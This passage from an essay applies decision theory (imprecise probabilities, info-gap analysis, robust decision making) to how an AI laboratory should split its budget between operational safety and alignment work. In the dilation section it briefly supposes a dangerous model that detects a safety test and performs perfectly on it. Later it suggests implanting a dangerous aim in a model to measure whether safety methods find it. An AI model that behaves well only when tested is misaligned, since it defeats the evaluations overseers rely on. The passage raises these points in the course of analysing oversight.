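### Who sets the ends of the range

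Rules that use the upper expected loss give a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range. The next table keeps the bottom at 0.01% and the best estimate at 0.1%.

| Top of the range | Maxmin choice | Values of α for which Plan B wins | Values of β for which Plan B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Plan B | Above 0.342 | All |
| 0.3% | Plan C | 0.224 to 0.793 | Above 0.3 |
| 1% | Plan C | 0.066 to 0.232 | Above 0.844 |
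| 5% | Plan C | 0.013 to 0.046 | Above 0.971 |

If the top of the range is 5%, the decision-maker must trust the best estimate almost completely to choose Plan B. Including a single view as high as Irving's, which is above 1% a year even if spread over 50 years, could therefore have a large effect. Leaving it out would also be a judgement, and a company that wanted to spend less on alignment would have a reason to leave it out.

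A related objection is that a range still has two exact ends. If 0.1% is too precise, so are 0.01% and 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. This reply works well for E-admissibility in the running example. Narrowing the range to 0.02%–0.8% leaves all three plans admissible, because the new range still includes both break-even probabilities. The reply works less well for the weighted rules, as the table shows.

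Making the range as wide as possible can prevent the decision-maker from learning, so it isn't a neutral solution either. Suppose *p* is either 0.01% or 1%, and the analyst allows any weight from 0 to 100% on the higher figure. The analyst then sees evidence that is three times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower, like the precursor incidents in the earlier calculation. Weights of 0 and 100% don't change in response to evidence, so the range still runs from 0 to 100%, a result philosophers call *belief inertia*.

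If the weights instead start between 10% and 90%, the same evidence moves them to between 25% and 96%. The lowest average probability rises from about 0.11% to 0.26%, just above the point where Plan C becomes best. Plan B and Plan C were both E-admissible before the evidence, but only Plan C is afterwards. The analyst had to exclude the most extreme weights in advance to learn anything, and had no data to justify excluding them.

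### Changing plans and refusing free information

A decision-maker with a single probability never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before choosing, because they can always ignore it. This guarantee can fail for a decision-maker with a range of probabilities.

Suppose an analyst gives equal chances to *p* = 0.01% and *p* = 0.3%. The average is 0.155%, so Plan B is best, and its expected loss is $42.5 million lower than Plan C's. A colleague offers to run a free safety test on the laboratory's models. The test may be reliable, but it may be completely misleading if a dangerous model detects the test and performs perfectly while a safe one makes harmless errors. The analyst has no idea how likely that is.

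Either a clean result or an alarm could now mean that *p* is 0.01% or that it is 0.3%, so after the test the analyst's single average of 0.155% widens to a range from 0.01% to 0.3%. This widening is called *dilation*. Under maxmin, the analyst will then choose Plan C whatever the result. But before the test, the analyst considers Plan C $42.5 million worse than Plan B, so refusing the test seems sensible.

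The analyst could avoid this by committing to Plan B in advance, but would have to stick to it even after coming to prefer Plan C. Heal and Millner note that economists have found a condition, called *rectangularity*, under which people who use maxmin don't reverse their plans. Here, rectangularity would require the credal set to include every combination of what the analyst might believe after a clean result and after an alarm. The range would then run from 0.01% to 0.3% before the test as well, and the analyst would choose Plan C from the start. This removes the inconsistency but discards the judgement that the two values of *p* were equally likely. Heal and Millner add that the smooth ambiguity model can handle a series of decisions without this restriction.

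Making decisions separately can also lead to a worse overall result. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who knows nothing about how likely a coin is to land heads. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and another does the opposite. Someone who judges each bet alone by its worst case will refuse both, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit.

The funder with two offices in the previous section has the same problem. Plans A and C are both E-admissible, but choosing A in one office and C in the other is worse than choosing Plan B in both, whatever *p* is. Elga took his example as evidence that rational people must have single probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics found rules for ranges that forbid refusing both bets, and that Elga accepted this. In practice, the funder can solve the problem by making the two decisions together, because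 Levi's rule then excludes the combination of A and C. This is harder when the decisions are made in different years, or by organisations that don't talk to each other.

### When the effect of the spending is uncertain too

So far, caution has mostly been a reason to favour alignment work. But the table's cuts in *p*, which the calculations treat as known, are among the least certain figures in the example. In Ellsberg's urn, people who dislike ambiguity choose the bet with known odds. Operational work is more like that bet than alignment work is, because a company can measure what its fixes prevent.

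Heal and Millner show that, under certain conditions, people who dislike ambiguity more should spend more on cutting greenhouse gas emissions if the spending brings the expected results under different models closer together, and less if it pushes them further apart. Alignment spending can do either. The table gives the gap between each plan's highest and lowest expected loss, in millions of dollars.

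| What is uncertain | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, from 0.01% to 1% | 9,702 | 8,910 | 8,415 |
| The effect of alignment work, from zero to the full cuts, with *p* at 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 150 |

Spending on alignment removes more expected loss when *p* is high, so it narrows the gap that comes from not knowing *p*. But it widens the gap that comes from not knowing whether the work will succeed, because the money is wasted if the work does nothing.

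If both *p* and the effect of alignment work are uncertain, and that work might achieve nothing, the worst case for every plan is *p* = 1% with no reduction in risk. The upper expected loss is then $10,160 million for Plan A, $10,220 million for Plan B and $10,340 million for Plan C. Maxmin, which selected Plan C when only *p* was uncertain, now selects Plan A. Raising the top of the range for *p* wouldn't change this, since no plan reduces the catastrophe risk in the worst case and Plan A still prevents the most operational harm.

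This reversal happens only if alignment work might have almost no effect. With the top of the range at 1%, maxmin selects Plan C again if the work is certain to achieve at least 24% of the cuts in the table, and Plan B if the share it is certain to achieve is between 7.5% and 24%. Evidence that alignment research achieves at least a quarter of what its supporters expect would therefore matter more to someone using this rule than a better estimate of *p*.

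Less extreme forms of caution give a different answer. Suppose the three values of *p* have the earlier weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, and alignment work is equally likely to have its full effect or none.

| Rule ($ million) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,640 | 1,640 | 1,723 |
| Smooth ambiguity, squared losses | 3,278 | 3,183 | **3,172** |
| Maxmin | **10,160** | 10,220 | 10,340 |

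Plans A and B are almost level on expected value. Moderate caution favours Plan C, because it gives more weight to the cases where *p* is high, and those are just the cases in which alignment work might succeed. Extreme caution favours Plan A, because it counts only the case in which the work fails. The decision-maker would have to raise the losses to roughly the 50th power, instead of squaring them, for the smooth rule to select Plan A too.

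## Info-gap analysis: how wrong an estimate can be before a plan fails

Many of the rules for ranges depend heavily on how high someone thinks *p* could be. Info-gap analysis does not need that figure. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result, starts from the best estimate, and works out how wrong that estimate could be before each plan falls short. The preferred plan allows the largest error.

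Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) describes an information gap as the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. The theory began in engineering and spread widely, and *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) lists studies of endangered species, monetary policy and the inspection of shipping containers. Nobody seems to have published an info-gap analysis of catastrophic AI risk. The closest study listed in *Info-Gap Economics* is on the design of neural networks that diagnose technical faults. The Technion's bibliography of the theory's basic works, *Foundations and Philosophy*, includes papers on voting, legal proof and quantum mechanics, but none on AI risk.

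### The three parts of the analysis

An analyst needs a model, a requirement and a description of the uncertainty. The model predicts the outcome of each plan. In the running example, it is the formula for expected loss, such as 220 + 0.90*pL* for Plan B. The requirement is the worst outcome the decision-maker will accept, such as an expected loss of $1,500 million a year. It must limit expected loss, because a limit on actual loss would rule out every plan that leaves any chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

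The description of the uncertainty is a series of sets that grow around the best estimate, each containing all the smaller ones. Their size is the *horizon of uncertainty*, *h*. For a best estimate of 0.1%, the set at horizon *h* could be:

0.1% × (1 − *h*) ≤ *p* ≤ 0.1% × (1 + *h*)

At *h* = 0 the set contains only 0.1%. At *h* = 0.5 it runs from 0.05% to 0.15%, and at *h* = 9 it reaches 1%, the top of the range assumed earlier. The lower end never goes below zero. The analyst doesn't estimate the true size of *h* or treat any value in a set as more likely than another.

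A plan's *robustness* is the largest *h* at which it meets the requirement for every value in the set. Expected loss always rises with *p*, so the analyst only has to check the top of each set. If the requirement is *R* million dollars, Plan B just meets it when

220 + 0.90 × 1,000 × (1 + *h*) = *R*, so *h* = (*R* − 1,120) ÷ 900

The top of the fraction is the margin between the requirement and the loss expected at the best estimate. The bottom is how fast the loss grows as the estimate gets worse. For Plan A the formula is (*R* − 1,140) ÷ 980, and for Plan C it is (*R* − 1,190) ÷ 850.

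| Requirement ($ million) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 | Fails | **0** | Fails |
| 1,500 | 0.37 | **0.42** | 0.36 |
| 2,380 | 1.27 | **1.40** | **1.40** |
| 3,000 | 1.90 | 2.09 | **2.13** |

With a requirement of $1,500 million, Plan B's robustness of 0.42 means that it still passes if *p* is as high as 0.142%.

### Trading the requirement against robustness

Robustness falls as the requirement gets stricter. A laboratory that chose Plan B and promised its board an expected loss of at most $1,120 million would have no margin, since any *p* above 0.1% would break the promise. Ben-Haim makes the general point in *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)* that a predicted outcome has no robustness to errors in the knowledge behind the prediction, so people should plan for something worse than they predict.

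Plans B and C are equally robust at a loss limit of $2,380 million. Plan B is more robust below that limit and Plan C above it. Ben-Haim proved that, for models like this one, two robustness curves cross only if the plan that looks better at the best estimate is more sensitive to error. Plan B's estimated loss is $70 million lower than Plan C's, but it grows by $900 million for each unit of *h*, against $850 million for Plan C. Plan A has a higher estimated loss than Plan B and is more sensitive to error, so it is never the most robust.

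The choice therefore depends on how large a loss the decision-maker will accept. Ben-Haim considers this an advantage, because cautious people can accept a modest result in exchange for more protection against surprises. In this example, relaxing the requirement moves money towards alignment work. A regulator who insists on a loss of no more than $1,500 million would choose Plan B, and one who would accept twice that loss would choose Plan C, because only a high *p* can make losses exceed a loose limit and Plan C does best when *p* is high. However, the extra protection is very small. At $3,000 million, Plan C meets the requirement for any *p* up to 0.313% and Plan B for any *p* up to 0.309%. In return for that difference, the regulator would accept an expected loss $70 million higher at the best estimate.

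It is also unclear where the requirement should come from. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim gives the example of a regulator who requires a failure probability below one in a million per year. All three plans would fail this requirement at the best estimate, since even Plan C leaves a probability of 850 in a million. The decision-maker would have to find a much better plan or a looser requirement, and the method doesn't help with either.

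### Opportuneness

A plan can also do better than expected. Its *opportuneness* is the smallest *h* at which a much better result becomes possible, so lower is better. Suppose the decision-maker would consider an expected loss of $500 million a windfall. Plan A could achieve it if *p* were 65% below the best estimate, Plan B at 69% below, and Plan C at 81% below. Plan A is the most opportune because it spends the least on a danger that would turn out to be small.

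Ben-Haim observes that people who work on health or technological safety care mainly about robustness, but suggests using opportuneness to break ties. Plans B and C are nearly tied at $3,000 million, so this advice would favour Plan B.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim's "innovation dilemma" is a choice between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is less well understood, such as a new immunisation programme with uncertain side effects. He advises keeping the familiar option if it would reliably meet the critical requirement, and switching to the new one if it clearly would not. If neither is clear, the decision-maker compares how robust the two options are.

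Plans A and B fit this description if the uncertain quantity is the effect of alignment work. Plan B's expected loss is $20 million lower at the best estimate, but the plan relies more on research whose effect nobody has measured. Suppose *p* is exactly 0.1%, and let *h* now be the fraction by which alignment work falls short of the cuts in the table. The expected loss in millions of dollars is 1,140 + 20*h* for Plan A and 1,120 + 100*h* for Plan B. Both equal $1,145 million when the work falls 25% short. With a requirement of $1,150 million, Plan A allows a shortfall of 50% and Plan B only 30%, so Plan A is more robust. A requirement of $1,130 million would rule out Plan A and leave only Plan B.

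In other ways the choice fits the dilemma badly. Ben-Haim's simplest version assumes that we know the outcome of staying with the familiar option. Operational work is familiar, but the outcome of Plan A is uncertain, because $980 million of its $1,140 million expected loss comes from the catastrophe. Better incident records would not make that part more certain. If *p* is the uncertain quantity, alignment work becomes the cautious option, as it was under most of the rules for ranges.

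In a comment on Ben-Haim's essay, the researcher Michael Smithson recalls a related dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't understand a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. This also resembles the evidence dilemma. In *Info-Gap Theory*, a lecture summary, Ben-Haim (2025) says the resolution of an innovation dilemma is "never unambiguous".

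### When robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust plan is often the one most likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He supports this with results he calls *proxy theorems*, in which robustness stands in for the probability of success.

One of them, in *Info-Gap Economics*, applies when the outcome depends on a single uncertain quantity and always moves in the same direction as that quantity rises. This is true when only *p* is uncertain. With a requirement of $1,500 million, Plan A succeeds if *p* is below about 0.137%, Plan B if below 0.142%, and Plan C if below 0.136%. Plan B succeeds whenever either of the others does, so no probability distribution for *p* could make it less likely to succeed than they are.

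A plan succeeds here if its expected loss stays within the requirement, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. Plan C makes a catastrophe least likely whatever *p* is. The theorem also doesn't account for how far a plan's expected loss exceeds the requirement. If *p* is 1%, all three plans exceed the $1,500 million requirement, but Plan B exceeds it by $380 million more than Plan C.

Another theorem covers several uncertain quantities but has stricter conditions. The outcome must be a weighted sum of those quantities, and the error in each plan's predicted outcome, divided by the plan's sensitivity to error, must have the same probability distribution for every plan. The running example doesn't meet these conditions once the effect of alignment work is uncertain, because the formula multiplies that effect by *p* instead of adding the two, and an error in the effect matters seven and a half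 times as much under Plan C as under Plan A. Ben-Haim also shows that robustness is often a poor guide to the probability of success when a target has both an upper and a lower limit, such as keeping inflation within a band, because a policy that helps with one limit tends to hurt with the other.

As further support, Ben-Haim cites evidence that robust strategies are common among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition would eliminate those who made worse bets. This kind of selection requires many repeated bets, so we can learn little from it about a catastrophe.

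### Is it a worst-case method?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap theory since 2006. He published two objections in a 2007 journal article and restated them at length in *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022).

The first is that the method is a form of maximin, the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. To find a plan's robustness, the analyst looks for the largest *h* at which the requirement holds for every value in the set, including the worst one. Sniedovich proves that the calculation is therefore a simple case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had written that it was "emphatically not a worst-case analysis". Sniedovich adds that engineers have used the same calculation since the 1960s, under the name *radius of stability*, to find how large a disturbance a system can take before it becomes unstable.

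Ben-Haim replies that a worst-case rule requires its user to say how bad things could get, while info-gap analysis requires them to say how bad a result they could accept. The answers can also differ. With a range for *p* that goes up to 1%, maxmin expected utility selects Plan C, whereas info-gap analysis with a $1,500 million requirement selects Plan B. Sniedovich answers that such comparisons are between two different problems, and that anyone could add the same requirement to a worst-case model.

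Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. In the running example, a requirement of $1,500 million selects the same plan as a worst-case rule with a highest *p* of 0.142%, and a requirement of $3,000 million selects the same plan as a worst-case rule with a highest *p* of 0.313%. But Ben-Haim has a practical point, since some people will find it easier to name a loss they could accept than a highest possible *p*. The objection shows that the theory is less original than its supporters have claimed, but it doesn't make the calculation wrong.

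### Searching near a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when the best estimate may be badly wrong and nobody can say which values are likely. But the analyst searches outward from that estimate and stops at the nearest value where the plan fails. Values further away don't affect the result, however large the unexplored area is. Sniedovich calls this area the "No Man's Land" of the analysis.

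Suppose an uncertain quantity lies between 0 and 100 and the best estimate is 20. Plan X succeeds if the true value is between 5 and 35, and Plan Y succeeds if it is between 10 and 100. Plan X has a robustness of 15, because it fails only if the estimate is off by more than 15 points in either direction. Plan Y has a robustness of 10, because it fails if the true value is more than 10 points below the estimate. Plan X therefore ranks higher under info-gap analysis, although it succeeds across 30 points of the scale and Plan Y succeeds across 90.

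This doesn't prove that Plan Y is better. Counting points on the scale treats every point as equally important, and a person who knows nothing about the probabilities has no basis for that either. In this example, the ranking also depends on how the analyst measures distance. If the analyst uses ratios, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.75 (35 ÷ 20) before Plan X fails and by a factor of 2 (20 ÷ 10) before Plan Y fails, so Plan Y becomes the more robust. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Review # 27* (2011), likes the simplicity of working from a single best model. But he warns that the choice of measure is likely to affect the result, and that even standard works on info-gap often don't discuss that choice.

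Ben-Haim denies that the method is only local. He argues that if robustness is large, the decision-maker can be confident over a wide area, and if it is small, confidence isn't justified. This is a fair answer when a plan is very robust, but it doesn't help to choose between plans like X and Y, and it gives little reason for confidence in the running example. With a requirement of $1,500 million, no plan has a robustness above 0.42, while the assumed range for *p* extends to *h* = 9. To cover that range, the decision-maker would have to accept an expected loss of at least $8,840 million and choose Plan C, as under maxmin.

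Jim Hall, who has used info-gap analysis to study floods, defended it differently. In passages that Sniedovich quotes in *Review # 29* (2011), Hall and a co-author assume that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and a later paper assumes that the true value will cluster to some extent around the estimate. Sniedovich objects that Ben-Haim's books contain no such assumption, and that assuming this contradicts a theory meant to work without likelihoods.

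Hall's assumption justifies searching outwards from the estimate, but an analyst who accepts it already knows something about the probabilities and could give them rough weights, as in the smooth ambiguity model. The assumption is also doubtful for *p*. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the two groups' estimates differed more than a hundredfold. When opinion is this divided, a best estimate in the middle may be a value that almost nobody believes.

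Hall and colleagues made a more modest claim in a later comparison of methods for climate policy. They said that info-gap analysis summarises the trade-offs for people to judge and doesn't strictly rank the options. Sniedovich points out that Ben-Haim's books do use robustness to rank options. Hall's version is still the safer way to use the method, because a decision-maker can learn from the robustness figures without having to choose the plan with the highest one.

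### When the effect of alignment work is uncertain too

The objection about searching near the estimate doesn't apply if *p* is the only uncertain quantity. Each plan then meets the requirement from zero up to some value of *p* and fails above it, so the analyst can't miss a distant region where a plan starts to succeed again. The requirement alone determines the ranking. Changing the best estimate to 0.05% would raise every robustness figure in the $1,500 million row but leave the plans in the same order. In *Review # 30* (2011), Sniedovich discusses another problem in which the ranking doesn't depend on the estimate, and asks what purpose the estimate and the sets around it serve. Here, the decision-maker could instead compare the highest *p* at which each plan meets the requirement.

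The estimate and the shape of the sets matter much more if the effect of alignment work is also uncertain, because the analyst must then decide how fast one uncertainty grows relative to the other. In the last row of this table, alignment work at horizon *h* may fall short of its expected effect by a fraction *h*, so it may achieve nothing once *h* reaches 1. In the middle row, the shortfall grows a quarter as fast. The requirement is $3,000 million in every row.

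| What is uncertain | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* only | 1.90 | 2.09 | **2.13** |
| *p*, and the effect of alignment work at a quarter of the rate | 1.87 | **1.93** | 1.89 |
| *p*, and the effect of alignment work at the same rate | **1.84** | 1.78 | 1.66 |

Each plan ranks first in one row, and nobody has data to show which row is right. Hayes and colleagues (2013, quoted by Sniedovich) reviewed info-gap studies in ecology, and their four main concerns included arbitrary choices of this kind and sensitivity to the initial estimate.

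The last row also shows the problem of Plans X and Y on a small scale. Plan A, the most robust there, does best near the estimate but slightly worse than Plans B and C over the whole range of values. Suppose *p* can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the effect anywhere from nothing to the full cuts. If all combinations count equally, Plan B meets the requirement in 28.6% of them, Plan C in 28.1% and Plan A in 28.0%.

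A decision-maker who can't defend any of these scales could use Ben-Haim's version of the method for problems without equations, which involves judging each option on five qualities that tend to make it robust: quick recovery, backup solutions, short-run flexibility, the ability to adjust goals and methods over time, and attention to all sides of the problem. For the safety budget, this might mean funding several independent approaches to alignment and keeping some money available to reallocate. These qualities have drawbacks. In Ben-Haim's example of nuclear weapons, several independent locks make an accidental explosion less likely, but any one of them could jam and stop the weapon from working in wartime. Similarly, dividing alignment money among many approaches protects against choosing the wrong one, but could leave each with too little to succeed.

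## Robust decision making and plans that adapt

In robust decision making (RDM), analysts run every plan through many possible futures, find the conditions in which each plan does badly, and use what they learn to design better plans. Unlike info-gap analysis, which searches outward from a best estimate, RDM doesn't need one. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method around 2000.

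Robust decision making grew out of an argument about war simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what use insight was if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

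*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) summarises a distinction that Steven Bankes of RAND drew between consolidative and exploratory models. A consolidative model combines established knowledge into one credible stand-in for the real system. An exploratory model shows how conclusions change across many plausible sets of assumptions, so it can be useful even if no single run is accurate. Robust decision making uses exploratory models.

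### Running every plan in many futures

In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast robust decision making (RDM) with the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which analysts settle on a forecast and then look for the best plan. People may argue over the forecast and never get to the plan, or they may agree on a forecast that is wrong, in which case the plan may fail. In RDM, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures that would make it fail.

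First, the people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the possible actions, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. For the safety budget, the goal is a low expected loss, the actions are Plans A, B and C, and the model is the formula for expected loss. Two quantities are uncertain. The annual chance of catastrophe, *p*, may be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The lowest value is below the range used so far and is included to cover views like those of the sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. Alignment work may have no effect, or it may produce half, all or double the cuts in the original table.

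These values combine into 16 futures, though real studies use hundreds or thousands. In either case, the next step is to calculate how every plan does in every future. The table gives the regret of Plans A, B and C, in that order, in millions of dollars.

| *p* | Work has no effect | Half the effect | Full effect | Double the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0 / 60 / 180 | 0 / 60 / 179 | 0 / 59 / 179 | 0 / 58 / 177 |
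| 0.01% | 0 / 60 / 180 | 0 / 56 / 174 | 0 / 52 / 167 | 0 / 44 / 154 |
| 0.1% | 0 / 60 / 180 | 0 / 20 / 115 | 20 / 0 / 70 | 100 / 0 / 20 |
| 1% | 0 / 60 / 180 | 470 / 130 / 0 | 1,120 / 380 / 0 | 2,420 / 880 / 0 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, for example, the expected loss is 160 + 0.96 × 10,000 = $9,760 million under Plan A and 340 + 0.70 × 10,000 = $7,340 million under Plan C. Plan C is the best plan there, so Plan A's regret is the difference, $2,420 million.

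One way to choose is *minimax regret*, a rule associated with Leonard Savage, which selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is $2,420 million for Plan A, $880 million for Plan B and $180 million for Plan C, so the rule selects Plan C.

Maxmin, the worst-case rule for ranges, selects Plan A if alignment work might achieve nothing. Minimax regret allows for the same possibility but selects Plan C. If the work achieves nothing, Plan C wastes $180 million compared with Plan A, but that is much less than Plan A gives up when the danger is high and the work succeeds. The choice still depends on the most extreme future, in which *p* multiplied by the effect of the work is 2%. If the highest product were below 0.6%, minimax regret would select Plan B, and if it were below 0.15%, Plan A.

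RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a plan does acceptably well. If a regret of up to $75 million is acceptable, Plan A passes in 12 futures, Plan B in 13 and Plan C in 5, so Plan B ranks first. The result depends heavily on the limit chosen.

| Highest acceptable regret ($ million) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **11** | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | **12** | 4 | 4 |
| 75 | 12 | **13** | 5 |
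| 100 | **13** | **13** | 5 |
| 150 | 13 | **14** | 6 |
| 180 | 13 | 14 | **16** |

Plan B has a regret of $60 million whenever alignment work has no effect, so it fails any lower limit in at least four futures. Plan C passes in every future if the limit is at least $180 million. Someone who sets the limit after seeing this table could pick one that favors any of the three plans.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

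Analysts next look for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails, a step known as *scenario discovery*. A computer searches for "boxes", which are ranges of uncertain quantities. A good box has high *coverage*, meaning that it contains most of the failures, and high *density*, meaning that it contains little else. It should also involve few quantities, so that it is easy to understand.

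The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box around all the futures and "peels" off a thin slice at a time (*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, 2025). The following example shows how this could work for Plan A, counting a regret above $75 million as failure.

| Futures left in the box | Number | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 4 | 25% | 100% |
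| *p* is at least 0.01% | 12 | 4 | 33% | 100% |
| *p* is at least 0.1% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| *p* is at least 0.1% and the work has some effect | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |
| *p* is 1% and the work has some effect | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% |

The analyst must choose between the last two boxes. The larger one includes two futures in which Plan A does well, and the smaller one misses a future in which it fails. Another algorithm, CART, divides all the futures into separate regions. It often achieves better coverage and density, but according to the same paper, studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

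The boxes become less accurate when there are many uncertain quantities. Helgeson describes a study of water supply in southern California with 16 uncertain inputs and a sample of 500 futures. The researchers chose two boxes, which used only three of the inputs. The boxes contained 75% of the failures, but the plan had succeeded in nearly two-fifths of the futures inside them. Managers got a description they could remember and discuss, but it lost a good deal of accuracy.

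The running example is simple enough to calculate exactly where each plan fails. Let *m* be the effect of alignment work as a multiple of the cuts in the original table. Plan A's expected loss exceeds Plan B's by 0.08*mpL* − $60 million. This difference is more than $75 million when *mpL* is above $1,687.5 million, so with *L* at $1 trillion, Plan A fails when *p* × *m* is above about 0.17%. Plan B fails above 0.39%, where Plan C is much better, and Plan C fails below 0.09%.

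If *p* is 1%, Plan A therefore fails even if alignment work is only about a sixth as effective as the table assumes. If *p* is 0.1%, Plan A fails only if the work is at least 1.7 times as effective as assumed. If *p* is 0.01%, Plan A can't fail, because the work would have to remove more than the whole risk.

### Improving the plans and showing the trade-offs

Knowing where a plan fails can suggest how to improve it. Lempert and colleagues helped the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California, reassess a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. They tested the plan against 200 futures and counted it as failing if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Three conditions had to occur together to cause the high costs: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of precipitation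 reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

The agency could wait to see whether that combination occurred. The researchers tested a version of the plan with the same early investments, in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and add measures if the gap passed a set size. This version failed in only about 30 futures. Expanding water recycling and the storage of surplus water reduced the number to 25, and the agency chose that plan. Going further would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis won support even from customers who doubted climate change, perhaps because they could accept the plan without accepting a forecast.

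Their other case shows how the last step, setting out the trade-offs, can change a debate. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a programme that shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of runs and found that the result depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after one. The government bodies had assumed it would pay them nothing. At almost any other level of compensation the programme saved taxpayers money, and Congress renewed it. RAND could show how much the official estimates depended on an unlikely assumption without predicting what a future Congress would do.

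The safety budget can also be made adaptive. Suppose it recurs for ten years, the true *p* and *m* stay the same, and after two years the organisation learns what they are and moves to the best plan at no cost. Its average regret over the decade is then a fifth of the figure in the regret table. Starting with Plan C keeps average regret within $75 million a year in all 16 futures, compared with 14 for Plan B and 13 for Plan A. Plan C still meets this limit in every future if learning takes up to four years.

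This seemingly strong argument for starting with alignment work and cutting back later depends on being able to learn that *p* is low or that the work is failing. As the earlier arithmetic showed, years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about *p*. An organisation that never gets good enough evidence to cut back will stay on Plan C, which in most of these futures costs it more than $100 million a year. The calculation also leaves out the costs of laying off a research team.

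### Signposts, triggers and pathways

An adaptive plan needs rules for when to change. A *signpost* is a quantity the organisation monitors, and a *trigger* is the value at which the plan changes. Helgeson illustrates the idea with Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. Its managers wanted to expand but did not know how air traffic, wind conditions or the main airline's plans would develop. In the adaptive plan, they would pay for noise insulation immediately, because a new runway was certain to be noisy. They would attract other airlines in case the main one moved its hub to Paris. They would also monitor emissions from planes using the airport, and a rise of more than 10% would trigger higher landing fees for the dirtiest planes.

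*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, extends this from one plan to a sequence of plans. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting the goal, called its *adaptation tipping point*. The tipping point is a condition rather than a date. If a sea wall is high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, for example, faster warming would bring that rise sooner but wouldn't change the wall's limit. Planners then map which measures could take over at each tipping point and which early choices would close off later ones. Planners for the Thames and the Dutch delta have used pathways of this kind.

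For the safety budget, the tipping points are the boundaries already calculated. Plan A stops being acceptable when *p* × *m* rises above 0.17%, and Plan B when it rises above 0.39%. A pathway could therefore run from A to B to C as the danger grows or alignment research improves. It could also run from Plan C to one of the other plans if *p* × *m* fell below 0.09%.

Nobody can measure *p* × *m* directly, as an engineer measures water level with a tide gauge, so a laboratory would have to track indicators of it. For *p*, it might track how well its models do on tests of dangerous abilities and how often they take serious unauthorised actions. For *m*, it might deliberately give a model a dangerous aim and record how often the laboratory's safety methods find and remove that aim. A set score on each indicator could serve as a trigger. But somebody would still have to judge how a test score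 relates to the probability of a catastrophe, which is the same judgement that made *p* so hard to estimate.

The trigger also has to come before the tipping point, because a new plan takes time to put into effect. If *p* × *m* doubled every year and a laboratory needed two years to hire and train an alignment team, it would have to act when *p* × *m* reached about 0.04%, a quarter of the 0.17% tipping point. Plan A would still have the lowest expected loss then, since its break-even with Plan B is 0.075%. Managers would be moving money away from Plan A because they expected *p* × *m* to keep rising.

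Setting the trigger low makes false alarms more likely. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage an organisation's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Monitoring also needs steady funding, or it declines into occasional checks that give no warning. If a danger arrives suddenly, the first unmistakable signal may be the catastrophe itself. Adaptive plans work best when trouble builds up slowly and people can observe it, which may be true of only some routes to an alignment catastrophe.

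### Does counting futures assume probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad examine *robust satisficing*, the rule that RDM's developers often recommend, which favours plans that do acceptably well over a wide range of futures. They see its appeal, because a plan that is best under one estimate of the probabilities may do terribly under others that the evidence also allows. Maxmin and the Hurwicz rule don't fully solve this problem, because maxmin uses only a plan's worst result and the Hurwicz rule uses only its worst and best.

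But to say that a plan does well in *more* futures, an analyst has to measure how much of the range each future represents. Counting 16 futures equally looks very much like giving each a probability of 1 in 16. That would mean a 25% chance that *p* is 1% and an average *p* of about 0.28%, which is the kind of precise estimate RDM was supposed to avoid. An analyst who accepted those probabilities could calculate expected losses and would find Plan C ahead of Plan B by about $1.5 million.

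The count also depends on which futures the analyst included. Plan B beats Plan A by a single future, the one in which *p* is 0.1% and alignment work has double its expected effect. If the highest multiplier for that effect were 1.5 instead of 2, each plan would pass in 13 futures.

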